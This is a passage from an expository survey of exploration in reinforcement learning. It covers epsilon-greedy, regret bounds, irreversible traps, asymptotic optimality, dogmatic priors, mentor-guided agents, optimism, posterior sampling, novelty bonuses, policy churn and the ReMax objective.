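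Epsilon-greedy choice can do worse than random play here. Once the agent has tried both buttons in a cell, the small penalty for moving right makes left look better, so with ε = 0.1 it goes right only 5% of the time. It gets through ten such cells in a row about once in 10¹³ episodes, compared with once in 1,024 for random play. Without any exploration, the agent would have no reason to look for the chest, because the treasure and the bomb cancel out on average and getting there incurs penalties. An agent that values information only one step ahead also fails. It stops going right as soon as it knows what the buttons in the first cell do, because moving right there again teaches it nothing immediately.

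The exponential wait comes from how these agents explore, and better exploration can avoid it. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, prove that an agent that plans its exploration can get close to the best possible return in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and the horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) under discounting. Their proof assumes the agent can observe the state, and it does not cover environments with too many states to treat one by one.

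### Lost reward: regret

Suppose one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.4. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 draws the worse arm on 5% of steps, even when its estimates rank the arms correctly. Each of these draws loses 0.2 reward on average, so the agent loses about 100 over 10,000 steps. An agent that always draws uniformly loses about 1,000 over the same number of steps.

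These losses are the agents' regret. For a bandit it is

regret after T steps = Σ Δ_a × E[N_a(T)],

where the sum runs over the arms, Δ_a is the gap between the average reward of arm a and that of the best arm, and N_a(T) is the number of times the agent draws arm a. With a fixed ε, regret grows in proportion to T forever.

Stopping exploration after a trial period doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent tries each arm m times and then always draws the one that paid more, with a coin flip to break ties. In the example above, this gives:

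| Tries of each arm | Chance of settling on the worse arm | Expected regret after 10,000 steps | Expected regret after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.6% | 373 | 37,200 |
| 50 | 2.2% | 53 | 4,400 |
| 100 | 0.22% | 24 | 450 |
| 200 | 0.003% | 40 | 45 |

Of these four trial periods, 100 tries per arm is best for the shorter run and 200 for the longer one. Whatever m is, the agent may settle permanently on the worse arm, so its expected regret eventually grows in proportion to T. An agent that doesn't know how long it will run has to keep trying the arm that looks worse, but less and less often.

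Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out in 1985 how often that has to be. Their lower bound applies to *consistent* algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in a given class. Here the class is all bandits whose arms pay 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise nothing. This condition excludes an algorithm that always draws the first arm, which has no regret if that arm happens to be the best but linear regret if it is not. A consistent algorithm must, for large T, draw the worse arm at least about

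ln T / [ 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) ] = ln T / 0.081

times on average. The denominator is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It measures how much evidence one draw of the worse arm provides, on average, against the hypothesis that this arm pays with probability 0.6. For T = 10,000 the formula gives about 114 draws. Each costs 0.2, so the leading term of the regret is about 23.

The bound comes from comparing the real bandit with one in which the second arm is slightly better than the first. The first arm is the same in both, so an agent can distinguish them only by drawing the second arm. If the second arm's reward probability is just above 0.6, the chance that n draws make it look like a 0.4 arm is roughly e^(−0.081n). An agent that then stopped drawing the second arm would lose an amount of reward proportional to T. To keep T × e^(−0.081n) small, n has to be about ln T / 0.081.

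Each tenfold increase in T therefore requires only about 28 more draws of the worse arm. An agent following this rate draws that arm on about 1.2% of steps around step 1,000, 0.12% around step 10,000 and 0.0012% around step 1,000,000. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 continues to draw it on 5% of steps.

The bound describes long-run behaviour and can be misleading for short runs. If the two arms produce a reward with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the formula gives about 11,500 draws of the worse arm in 10,000 steps, which is impossible. With such a small gap, 10,000 steps are too few for the bound to apply.

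### A problem in which exploration should never fade

Exploration can taper off in a two-armed bandit because there is a best arm to find. In *Exploration Unbound*, Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) construct a problem with no best action. They introduce it with a student who guesses the opening digits of π. The teacher rewards a correct sequence and penalises a wrong one, and both the reward and the penalty grow with the length of the sequence.

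In the formal version, the agent guesses an endless hidden sequence of random whole numbers. In one instance, each number is 4 on average, and the agent earns 2ᵏ for guessing the first k numbers correctly and loses 2ᵏ⁻¹ for getting them wrong. An agent that knows the first k numbers can earn 2ᵏ on every step by repeating them. If it also guesses the next number, it has a one in four chance of earning 2ᵏ⁺¹ and otherwise loses 2ᵏ. A guess therefore loses 0.25 × 2ᵏ on average, but a correct one doubles what the agent can earn on every later step.

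Arumugam and colleagues prove that an agent is not optimal in this problem if it always explores or if it ever stops exploring. For any finite number of steps, there is an optimal policy that at each step has a nonzero probability of exploring and of repeating what it knows. They conjecture that in this instance both probabilities approach one half as the number of steps grows.

The result depends on having infinitely many actions and rewards without an upper limit. With bounded rewards, if repeating the known sequence were the best choice today, it would still be the best choice tomorrow, because the agent would have learned nothing in between. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that language models may face a similar problem, since a better response to a prompt may always exist, but their argument would apply only if the reward for better responses grew without limit. Their agent also doesn't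 explore uniformly, since it always builds on the longest sequence it knows.

### Irreversible harm: traps

In a bandit, an agent that makes a bad draw loses some reward but can draw again. A *trap* is a state from which no later action can recover the lost reward. For example, a robot that falls down a stairwell and breaks is in a trap.

Small risks compound over many exploratory steps. If each step has a probability p of being fatal, the agent survives n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.001, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

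Reducing exploration over time helps only if the agent reduces it so fast that it practically stops. Suppose an agent keeps returning to a state where one of two actions is fatal, and takes that action only when a random draw selects it. Its chances of survival depend on how ε changes with the number of visits n:

| ε at the nth visit | Survives 100 visits | Survives 10,000 visits | Survives forever |
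|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | practically 0% | 0% |
| 1/n | 5.6% | 0.56% | 0% |
| 1/n² | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Under the schedule 1/n, the agent tries every action endlessly, as GLIE requires, so it is certain to take the fatal action eventually. Under 1/n², it has a 36% chance of surviving forever, but only because it makes fewer than two exploratory draws on average. If the untried action had been the best one instead of a fatal one, this agent might never have found out.

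The convergence theorems for Q-learning rule out traps by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Kearns and Singh allow non-ergodic environments, but under discounting they guarantee only that the agent ends up with a policy that is nearly optimal from the state it has reached. This is because the agent can't make up for rewards it lost early on. They also mention earlier work that gave the agent a reset button, which removes traps.

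### Optimal from wherever the agent ends up

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) applies the same kind of standard to a much larger class of environments, which includes every environment that a deterministic computer program could simulate, even if its rules change over time or depend on everything that has happened so far. Later work adds chance. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the best possible expected return from its current situation and its own policy's expected return shrinks to zero. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

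Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, an agent that has entered an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

Even so, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discounting rule. Their proof uses an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row, so it would never discover if a long enough run of "down" made every later "down" give a reward of 1.

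An agent that randomises can avoid this problem by making long exploratory stretches less and less likely without ever ruling them out. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs such an agent, Inq, whose probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn. Inq meets the strong standard if its horizon does not grow over time. No computer could run Inq on the full class of environments, and according to the paper, no computable policy can meet the standard there.

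Epsilon-greedy exploration does not meet it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent with ε = 1/t may fail to learn about something visible only once every 2ᵗ steps. An agent whose ε decays more slowly may still miss even rarer events.

### The theorem about curiosity and the cat

Cohen and colleagues also prove that meeting the standard is dangerous. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their main assumption, "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the true environment leads towards near-maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, every event is certain either to happen or to become inaccessible.

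An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a particular course of action, followed for a fixed number of steps, would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that the agent will either be destroyed or reach a point after which such opportunities no longer keep recurring. The proof has three steps:

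1. Suppose the agent follows some course of action in a recurring situation only finitely often, say 20 times. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the 21st time, and pays the maximum reward forever after that.
2. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same in both. In the second, it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that meets the standard in every environment must therefore try every such course of action infinitely often.
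3. One of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least q each time. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which goes to zero.

A second theorem reaches a slightly weaker conclusion for weakly optimal agents. They may still have opportunities to destroy themselves, but the share of time in which they do must approach zero. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything in this way, even when "No Heaven" is false.

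The conclusion does not determine which of the two outcomes occurs. The second outcome, in which destruction becomes inaccessible, also occurs if someone fences off every cliff, and a chess program cannot destroy itself in the first place. Cohen and colleagues call this outcome "incapacitation" because they think an advanced agent in the real world could lose all access to its own destruction only by losing much of its power to act. That is plausible but not part of the proof. The theorem also gives no time limit, so destruction could be very far off.

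The result applies only to agents that do not rule out any computable environment, and no practical system meets that standard. But the conflict between endless trials and survival also arises in small problems, as the table of survival chances shows. An agent can avoid this conflict only by leaving some possibilities untested. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, so he couldn't rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

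### A prior that prevents all exploration

Some agents explore too little. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each environment it might be in. It updates these probabilities as it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return under its current beliefs. It therefore explores only when it expects the information to gain it at least as much reward as it loses by exploring. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, is a Bayesian agent with a prior over all computable environments.

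Cohen and colleagues give an example of how such an agent stops exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives no reward until some unknown step, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to this step never coming and 25% to action 1 giving a reward from the start. With γ = 0.9 and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying action 1 once at the start is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability it assigns to action 1 never giving one rises to 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries action 1 again, even if it starts giving a reward at step 101.

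Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the prior can stop the agent from ever exploring. For any computable policy π, they build a *dogmatic prior* that puts most of its weight on one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

As long as the agent follows π, the special environment predicts the same observations as the rest of the prior, so nothing the agent observes lowers its belief in that environment. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that deviating would leave it with no reward from then on. With rewards between 0 and 1, deviating is then worth at most 0.01, and the agent sticks to π as long as it expects more than that from following it. In the bandit whose arms give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on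 the worse arm forever. In a task where the agent gets 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, it can follow a rule that is right only a third of the time, although coin flips would be right half the time.

Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but they know of no accepted criterion for a natural one. They also note that ergodic Markov decision processes are an important exception, because there a Bayesian agent whose horizon keeps growing does become asymptotically optimal. The threat works only because the agent believes in traps it could not escape. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), accordingly states the problem for environments from which recovery may be impossible.

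The usual remedy is to add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that were the true one. But according to Cohen and colleagues, the Thompson sampling agent, among others, will be destroyed or incapacitated. Leike and Hutter had already noted that BayesExp, another agent with added exploration, must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. An agent that stops may have failed or acted prudently, depending on whether the danger it avoids is real, and it can't find that out without taking the risk.

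### How much exploration is enough

Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, proposes a measure of how much an agent still has to explore before it can act optimally. For each environment ν that the agent considers possible, take the policy that would be best there. Compare what this policy would earn in ν with what the agent currently estimates it would earn. Exploration potential is the average of these differences, weighted by the agent's current beliefs:

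EP = Σ_ν w(ν) × | V*(ν) − V̂(π*_ν) |.

Here w(ν) is the agent's current probability for ν, V*(ν) is the best possible return in ν from the agent's current situation, and V̂(π*_ν) is the agent's estimate for the policy that achieves it.

Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, and arm B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. The agent's estimate for B is 0.5. If B pays 1, then B is the best arm and its estimate is off by 0.5. If B pays 0, then A is the best arm and its estimate is right. So EP = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, and trying B once reduces it to zero. Adding an arm C that pays 0.1 or 0.2 leaves EP unchanged, because C is never the best arm. An agent designed only to learn as much as possible about its environment would try C as well.

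A low exploration potential is sufficient for acting well because of the inequality

loss of the greedy policy ≤ (error in its own estimated return) + EP / w(μ),

where μ is the true environment. Leike assumes that μ is one of the environments the agent considers possible, and that the agent learns to predict the return of whatever policy it follows. If it then explores enough for EP to go to zero and gradually phases exploration out, its loss also goes to zero.

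A vanishing exploration potential is also necessary for an agent to learn to act optimally in every environment it considers possible, provided each environment has a clearly unique best policy. Without uniqueness, the agent could settle on a policy that is as good as the best one but quite different from it, and never learn what the best one is worth.

In one of Leike's experiments, a bandit's four arms give a reward with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. An agent that always draws the first arm has no regret, but its exploration potential hardly falls. Exploration potential takes every environment into account, and always drawing the first arm would do badly in a bandit where another arm was best.

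Another of Leike's examples shows how badly uniform exploration distributes its draws. Three arms have normally distributed rewards with averages of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. If the variance is 1, the Lai–Robbins bound for 10,000 steps gives about 1,840 draws of the second arm but only about 7 of the third, which is easy to recognise as bad. Uniform exploration draws each arm about 3,333 times and has a regret of about 5,670, compared with about 196 for the leading term of the bound.

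Exploration potential measures learning but doesn't measure safety. It is zero once an agent has learned that it is in a trap where every policy earns nothing, because the agent's estimates are then all correct. Leike also leaves open how fast exploration potential should fall, and calculating it requires a full set of beliefs about possible environments.

### Mentors, safe policies and what they assume

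Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor who already knows how to avoid disaster. Their Bayesian agent, Mentee, normally takes whichever action it expects to earn the most reward, but sometimes hands control to the mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same situation, and that its probability of handing over control goes to zero. The proof works because Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn, and if it kept handing over control at some fixed rate, it would have to gain an infinite amount of information.

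The proof assumes that the horizon is bounded and that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers possible. Safety also requires that the mentor would not cause the disaster in question. The mentor does not have to be good at the task, but the guarantee is weaker if the mentor performs badly. Mentee can still come to harm when it acts on its own judgement, because it may wrongly expect a dangerous action to be safe.

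Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps that gave a penalty of 30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor for help on about 7% of steps. The idea can therefore work on a small scale, but the comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee could get help from the mentor.

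Other proposals replace the mentor's judgement with different knowledge. Cohen and colleagues list many of them, and each depends on an assumption that the agent cannot safely test for itself:

| Approach | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Take an action only if the mentor has taken it in the same state | The agent can recognise states exactly, and the mentor sometimes takes the best action |
| Let a supervisor block dangerous actions | The supervisor recognises the danger in time |
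| Take only actions that probably allow a return to the current state | The agent can already predict which actions are reversible |
| Stay close to states the agent has already seen | Similar states are similarly safe |
| Plan for the worst case within a margin of error | The margin includes the true risks |
| Explore in a simulator | The simulator reproduces the real dangers |

The first approach comes from Kosoy, who proved that total regret stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. This condition requires the mentor, rather than the agent's random moves, to provide coverage. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking to their own method where blocking is reliable, because it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they expect that in complex environments a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are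 unfamiliar, and would not recognise the danger if the agent began one.

The mentor can also be a policy that people already trust, so a safe but mediocre older controller could supervise its successor. In general environments, Cohen and colleagues know of no guarantees stronger than matching a mentor, except ones that also lead to destruction or incapacitation.

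## How successful agents direct their exploration

*Directed exploration* avoids much of the inefficiency of uniform exploration by favouring actions or states that the agent knows less about. Some methods add a margin to uncertain estimates, some act on a random draw from the agent's beliefs, and others reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Yet many successful agents used none of these methods, and one reason may be that agents with neural networks explore even without a method designed to make them do so.

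### Optimism

An optimistic agent rates each action by the highest value that is still statistically plausible, then takes the action with the highest rating. In a bandit the usual rating is an *upper confidence bound*, for example

average reward of the arm + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of draws so far and n the number of draws of that arm. Suppose an agent has drawn one arm 90 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.4. The bounds are 0.92 and 1.36, so the agent draws the arm that looks worse. If that arm's average stays at 0.4, the agent returns to the other after 25 more draws. Because ln t keeps growing, it never abandons an arm for good, but it draws a poor one less and less often. Its regret grows in proportion to ln T, as in the Lai–Robbins bound, though with a larger constant.

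In a task with many steps, the agent adds such margins to its Q-values. The updates pass the margins back to earlier steps, so a large margin on an untried action also raises the value of the actions that lead to it. An optimistic agent can therefore plan a long route to something it knows little about. Researchers call this *deep exploration*, and the hunt for the treasure chest requires it.

Common optimistic algorithms add up their margins over many steps, which can make the total too large. *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) gives an example with two roads. One has a known reward of 1. The other has τ steps whose average rewards are unknown. The agent's beliefs about these averages are independent and centred on 0, each with a standard deviation of σ/√τ, so the standard deviation of their total is σ, however many steps there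 are. But adding a separate margin for each step gives a total margin of cσ√τ, where c sets the degree of optimism.

With σ = 0.2 and c = 1, the margin is 0.2 if the unknown road has one step and 2 if it has 100. The agent therefore takes the 100-step road, although each version has only about a 3 in 10 million chance of being worth more than 1. A smaller c would fix this case but make the agent too cautious on short roads. The same error arises when an action leads at random to one of N states. The uncertainties about those states partly cancel out, but the algorithms average the margins as if there were no cancellation, which overstates the combined uncertainty by a factor of √N. Osband and Van Roy think an optimistic algorithm could combine uncertainties correctly, but the computation may be intractable.

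### Posterior sampling and randomised value functions

In *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. In a bandit, it draws a plausible average reward for each arm and picks the arm with the highest. Suppose the agent has tried each of two arms ten times, with six successes on the first and four on the second. If it initially considered every success rate equally likely, it picks the second arm about 20% of the time. After 100 tries of each arm, with 60 and 40 successes, it does so about 0.2% of the time.

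The agent thus tries each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best. On the two roads above, it takes the unknown one about 3 times in 10 million, whatever the number of steps. Osband and Van Roy also compare posterior sampling with UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm, on RiverSwim, a small test problem in which the agent has to swim against a current to reach the larger reward. Posterior sampling learned much faster, but the comparison covers only one problem and two algorithms.

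In tasks with many steps, the agent must keep the same draw for a whole episode. In the treasure hunt, an agent that draws an environment with treasure in the chest keeps going right until it reaches the chest. If it drew again at every step, about half of its draws would put a bomb in the chest, and it would almost never get through 50 steps without turning away.

Keeping beliefs about a whole environment is impractical in large problems, so *randomised value functions* apply the idea directly to the Q-values. One version trains several networks on differently randomised copies of the same data and picks one at random to choose the actions in each episode. The networks give similar estimates where the agent has plenty of data but different ones where it has little, so the chosen network sometimes gives an untried action a high value. The method works only as well as the differences between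 estimates reflect real uncertainty. If all the networks undervalue an action the agent has hardly tried, the agent may not try it again.

### Novelty bonuses

A third method adds a bonus for novelty to the task reward. The bonus is typically proportional to 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s. An action the agent has taken four times therefore brings half the bonus of one it has taken once. The agent favours actions that lead to rarely visited states, including distant ones, because the bonus counts towards the return like any other reward.

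Counting fails when the state is a screen image, since almost every image is new. *Random Network Distillation* (RND) replaces the count with a prediction error:

bonus = ‖ f̂(s′) − f(s′) ‖²

Here f is a neural network with fixed random weights, and f̂ is a second network that learns to reproduce f's output on the states the agent visits. The error should be small for familiar states and large for new ones.

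In the preprint *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal tested a novelty bonus on a grid of 2,500 positions with no task reward. A true measure of novelty can only fall during training, but in one corner the bonus rose from 0 in episode 10 to about 0.2 in episode 20. The agent trained to maximise the bonus was also poor at collecting it. By episode 20, it earned 0.6 in bonuses per episode, while a policy that moved at random would have earned 21.5. One reason is that the bonus changes faster than the policy can adapt.

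The researchers then replaced the bonus with one that does not depend on novelty, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is another random network whose last layer they re-randomised at intervals. They tested it on 13 Atari games in which RND does much better than plain PPO. On a scale where PPO scores 0 and RND scores 1, the random bonus scored 0.73 overall, and it beat RND in seven games. It scored only 0.22 in Montezuma's Revenge. When they left the last layer fixed, the overall score fell to 0.37.

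So at least in these games, most of RND's benefit may not depend on measuring novelty. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that rewards which vary from state to state push the policy into different behaviour, whatever they measure. The theorem of Ng and co-authors shows that a bonus of this form does not change which policy is best as long as Φ stays fixed, so its benefit probably comes from disturbing the learning process.

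In *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the agent draws a random vector z at the start of each episode and receives an extra reward of φ(s)·z in each state s, where φ(s) is a list of features computed by a network. The policy and the value estimate both take z as an input, so the agent can learn a different behaviour for each z instead of treating the extra reward as noise. In a grid of four rooms with no task reward, an agent trained with PPO stayed mostly in its starting room, while an agent trained with the new method visited all four.

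On 57 Atari games, with five runs each, Random Latent Exploration was more likely than not to beat PPO, RND and NoisyNet (which adds learned noise to the network's weights) on a randomly chosen game. It failed on Montezuma's Revenge, but it also beat PPO in most of nine simulated robot tasks. Unlike posterior sampling, it draws from the same distribution throughout training, so its exploration does not become more focused as the agent learns.

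### Why simple noise stayed common

In the same Atari tests, RND and NoisyNet each had a less than 50% chance of beating plain PPO, which explores only by sampling from its own policy. Mahankali and colleagues say their choice of network may have contributed to this result.

The finding fits earlier work by Taïga and co-authors, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020). Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) report in *Temporally-Extended ϵ-Greedy Exploration* that, in this earlier work, several bonus methods performed about equally well on hard exploration games and significantly worse than epsilon-greedy on the others. Mahankali and colleagues describe an earlier version of the result more mildly, saying that bonuses and noise perform similarly on average over a broad range of tasks. By both accounts, success in a few famous games such as Montezuma's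 Revenge was a poor predictor of performance elsewhere.

Dabney and colleagues suggest why so many agents, from Atari players to a controller for cooling data centres, relied on simple noise. Methods with strong guarantees usually don't scale to large problems, while the practical ones are complicated and often work badly outside the tasks they were designed for. Epsilon-greedy also has two advantages of its own:

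- Its random moves do not depend on what the agent has learned, so a bad estimate cannot corrupt the exploration rule and lead to worse data, which would lead to worse estimates.
- It gives every sequence of actions some probability, however small, so it never rules out a solution.

Epsilon-greedy exploration may be all an agent needs in the many games with a short effective horizon. It is weaker when the agent needs to go far from its usual path, because each random move is independent of the last. On an open grid with four directions and ε = 0.1, an agent whose learned policy heads south takes ten consecutive steps east with probability 0.025¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁶.

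In *temporally extended epsilon-greedy*, an exploring agent draws a random duration as well as a random action, and repeats the action for that many steps. The rest of the time it follows the learned policy, as in ordinary epsilon-greedy. If the agent explores on one decision in ten, chooses among four directions, and draws a duration of at least ten steps one time in ten, it starts a run of ten or more steps east on 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25% of its decisions. Dabney and colleagues report better exploration on a large set of tasks, with especially strong results when the durations are modelled on how animals forage.

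The method favours places the agent can reach by repeating one action, so it helps only where such runs lead somewhere useful. In the treasure hunt, pressing one button many times is no better than pressing buttons at random. A poor choice of durations can destroy coverage. If an agent that always explores moves along a one-way chain in runs whose lengths are all multiples of k steps, it can choose a new action only at every kth state. Allowing single-step runs restores coverage.

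### Exploration by accident

An agent that stores its value estimates in a table and never makes random moves can get stuck on one action permanently. When a neural network estimates the values instead, an update for one state also changes the estimates for other states, often by enough to change which action ranks highest there.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes an agent's top-rated action. They trained two value-based agents on 15 Atari games. Each update changed the top-rated action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, which has a different architecture and training set-up. At a rate of 10%, the top-rated action in each state would change about a million times over the ten million updates of a typical run.

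In a survey, more than 50 practitioners guessed how many updates it would take for the top-rated action to change in 10% of states. Their median guess was 1,000, but the actual number was about one. Most of these changes do not seem to be improvements. In Pong, the top-rated action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's play had stopped improving.

To test whether churn matters for exploration, the researchers trained Double DQN in four ways, with or without random moves and with or without most of the churn, using three runs per game. They removed random moves by setting ε to 0 after the first 2% of training. They removed most of the churn by having the agent act on an older copy of its network, refreshed every 120,000 frames (about 7,500 updates).

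| Random moves (ε = 0.01) | Churn while acting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the usual performance |
| no | yes | good performance in many games |
| yes | mostly removed | sometimes worse |
| no | mostly removed | collapse in most games |

Schaul and colleagues call churn *implicit* exploration because it makes the agent try new things as a side effect of learning, not by design. Even an agent that always takes its top-rated action behaves differently from one update to the next. The network updates only once every 16 frames, so a changed preference lasts for a while and can affect several related states. This resembles posterior sampling more than epsilon-greedy, but the changes do not reflect how uncertain the agent is. Churn probably also favours actions whose estimates are close to the best. That helps when a random move could be fatal, but it is a drawback when the agent has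 to try something that looks much worse to get unstuck.

The agent needs far less churn than it has. In further runs, refreshing the acting copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit. Churn persisted when the researchers trained on a fixed set of data and when they replaced Q-learning's targets with observed returns, but it dropped sharply when they froze all but the last layer of the network. The most likely cause is therefore the combination of deep networks and noisy updates.

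In practice, then, ε understates how much a deep Q-learning agent explores. The experiments do not show that churn is enough in general, because the agents still made random moves at the start of training and ε > 0 made a difference in some games.

### Scoring a policy on its best attempt

All the deliberate methods above add something to the search for reward, whether a margin, a random draw or a bonus. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, start from the observation that exploration is useful only if the agent will get another chance. An agent with a single attempt should take the action it currently rates best. Their objective, ReMax, therefore scores a policy on the best of M attempts:

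J_M(π) = E_μ [ E_{A₁, …, A_M ∼ π} [ max( μ_{A₁}, …, μ_{A_M} ) ] ]

The outer average is over the agent's beliefs about the arms' values μ, and the inner average is over M arms drawn independently from the policy. With M = 1, this is the ordinary expected reward.

In one of their examples, exactly one of two arms pays 1 and the other pays nothing. The agent believes with 75% probability that the paying arm is arm 1. If the policy draws arm 1 with probability p, then

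J_M = 0.75 × [1 − (1 − p)^M] + 0.25 × [1 − p^M].

The best p depends on the number of attempts:

| Attempts M | Best probability of drawing arm 1 | Expected reward of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

With more than one attempt, drawing the same arm again is useless, so the best policy spreads its draws across arms. For M = 2, it draws each arm with the probability that it is the rewarding one, as posterior sampling would here. This lowers the average reward on any single draw from 0.75 to 0.625.

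How often ReMax draws an uncertain arm also depends on how much that arm might be worth. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 2, while the other's value is x with probability 1/x and otherwise 0, so its expected value is 1 whatever x is. With two attempts, the best policy under ReMax never draws the uncertain arm if x is 2 or less, draws it 25% of the time if x is 4, and 31% of the time if x is 10. A policy trained with an entropy bonus would draw it equally often for every x, because it depends only on the arms' expected values.

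Once the agent knows the rewards, the best policy under ReMax is again to draw the best arm every time, whereas under an entropy bonus the best policy still sometimes draws other arms. For two arms with rewards 1 and 0, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^M, where p is the probability of drawing the better arm. This is highest at p = 1 for any M, but M still affects how quickly the policy gets there. At p = 0.9, the slope of the objective is 1 for M = 1 but only 0.2 for M = 2, so the policy loses its remaining randomness more slowly with M = 2.

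ReMax can help a policy gradient that has started badly. In the earlier bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average update raised the second-best arm's parameter 1.7 times as fast as the best arm's. Under ReMax with M = 4, the best arm's parameter rises faster, by 0.115η compared with 0.083η for the second-best arm's. ReMax credits an action only for how much it beats the best of the other M − 1 draws, and the second-best arm seldom beats all three.

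Nishimori and colleagues first tested the objective on ten-armed bandits, in 256 runs of 1,000 draws each. Its regret was similar to that of upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, and lower than that of softmax choice.

An agent in a larger environment usually can't return to the same state to try again, so the researchers use its Q-values to estimate what the other attempts would have earned. They add this to PPO, call the result RePPO, and let M take fractional values, written m. They treat the network's constantly changing estimates as if they were draws from the agent's beliefs, instead of modelling uncertainty explicitly.

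RePPO did best at m between 1.2 and 1.4 on MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games, with ten runs per game. It outperformed PPO with an entropy bonus and PPO with RND, and its policy stayed more random than that of PPO with an entropy bonus. But the researchers tuned m for these games and ran the PPO baselines at their default settings. On Craftax, a much larger survival game, the results were closer:

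| Method | Share of the maximum reward (standard deviation over five runs) |
|---|---|
| PPO with a Q-value critic | 9.31% (0.93) |
| The same with an entropy bonus | 11.85% (0.26) |
| PPO with RND and an entropy bonus | 11.68% (0.30) |
| RePPO, m = 1.2 | 11.87% (0.16) |
| RePPO, m = 1.4 | 10.79% (0.19) |

ReMax thus matched a well-chosen entropy bonus in these games without needing one, but it did not find a better policy, and m needed tuning just as the weight of a bonus does. At m = 1.2, the objective is close to the ordinary one. Nishimori and colleagues say that RePPO's behaviour in the games looked more like added randomness than deep exploration. A follow-up, *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), attributes deep exploration to ReMax only when it is combined with posterior sampling. RePPO also needs a Q-value for every action, so it suits tasks with few actions.

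### Whether exploration is the bottleneck

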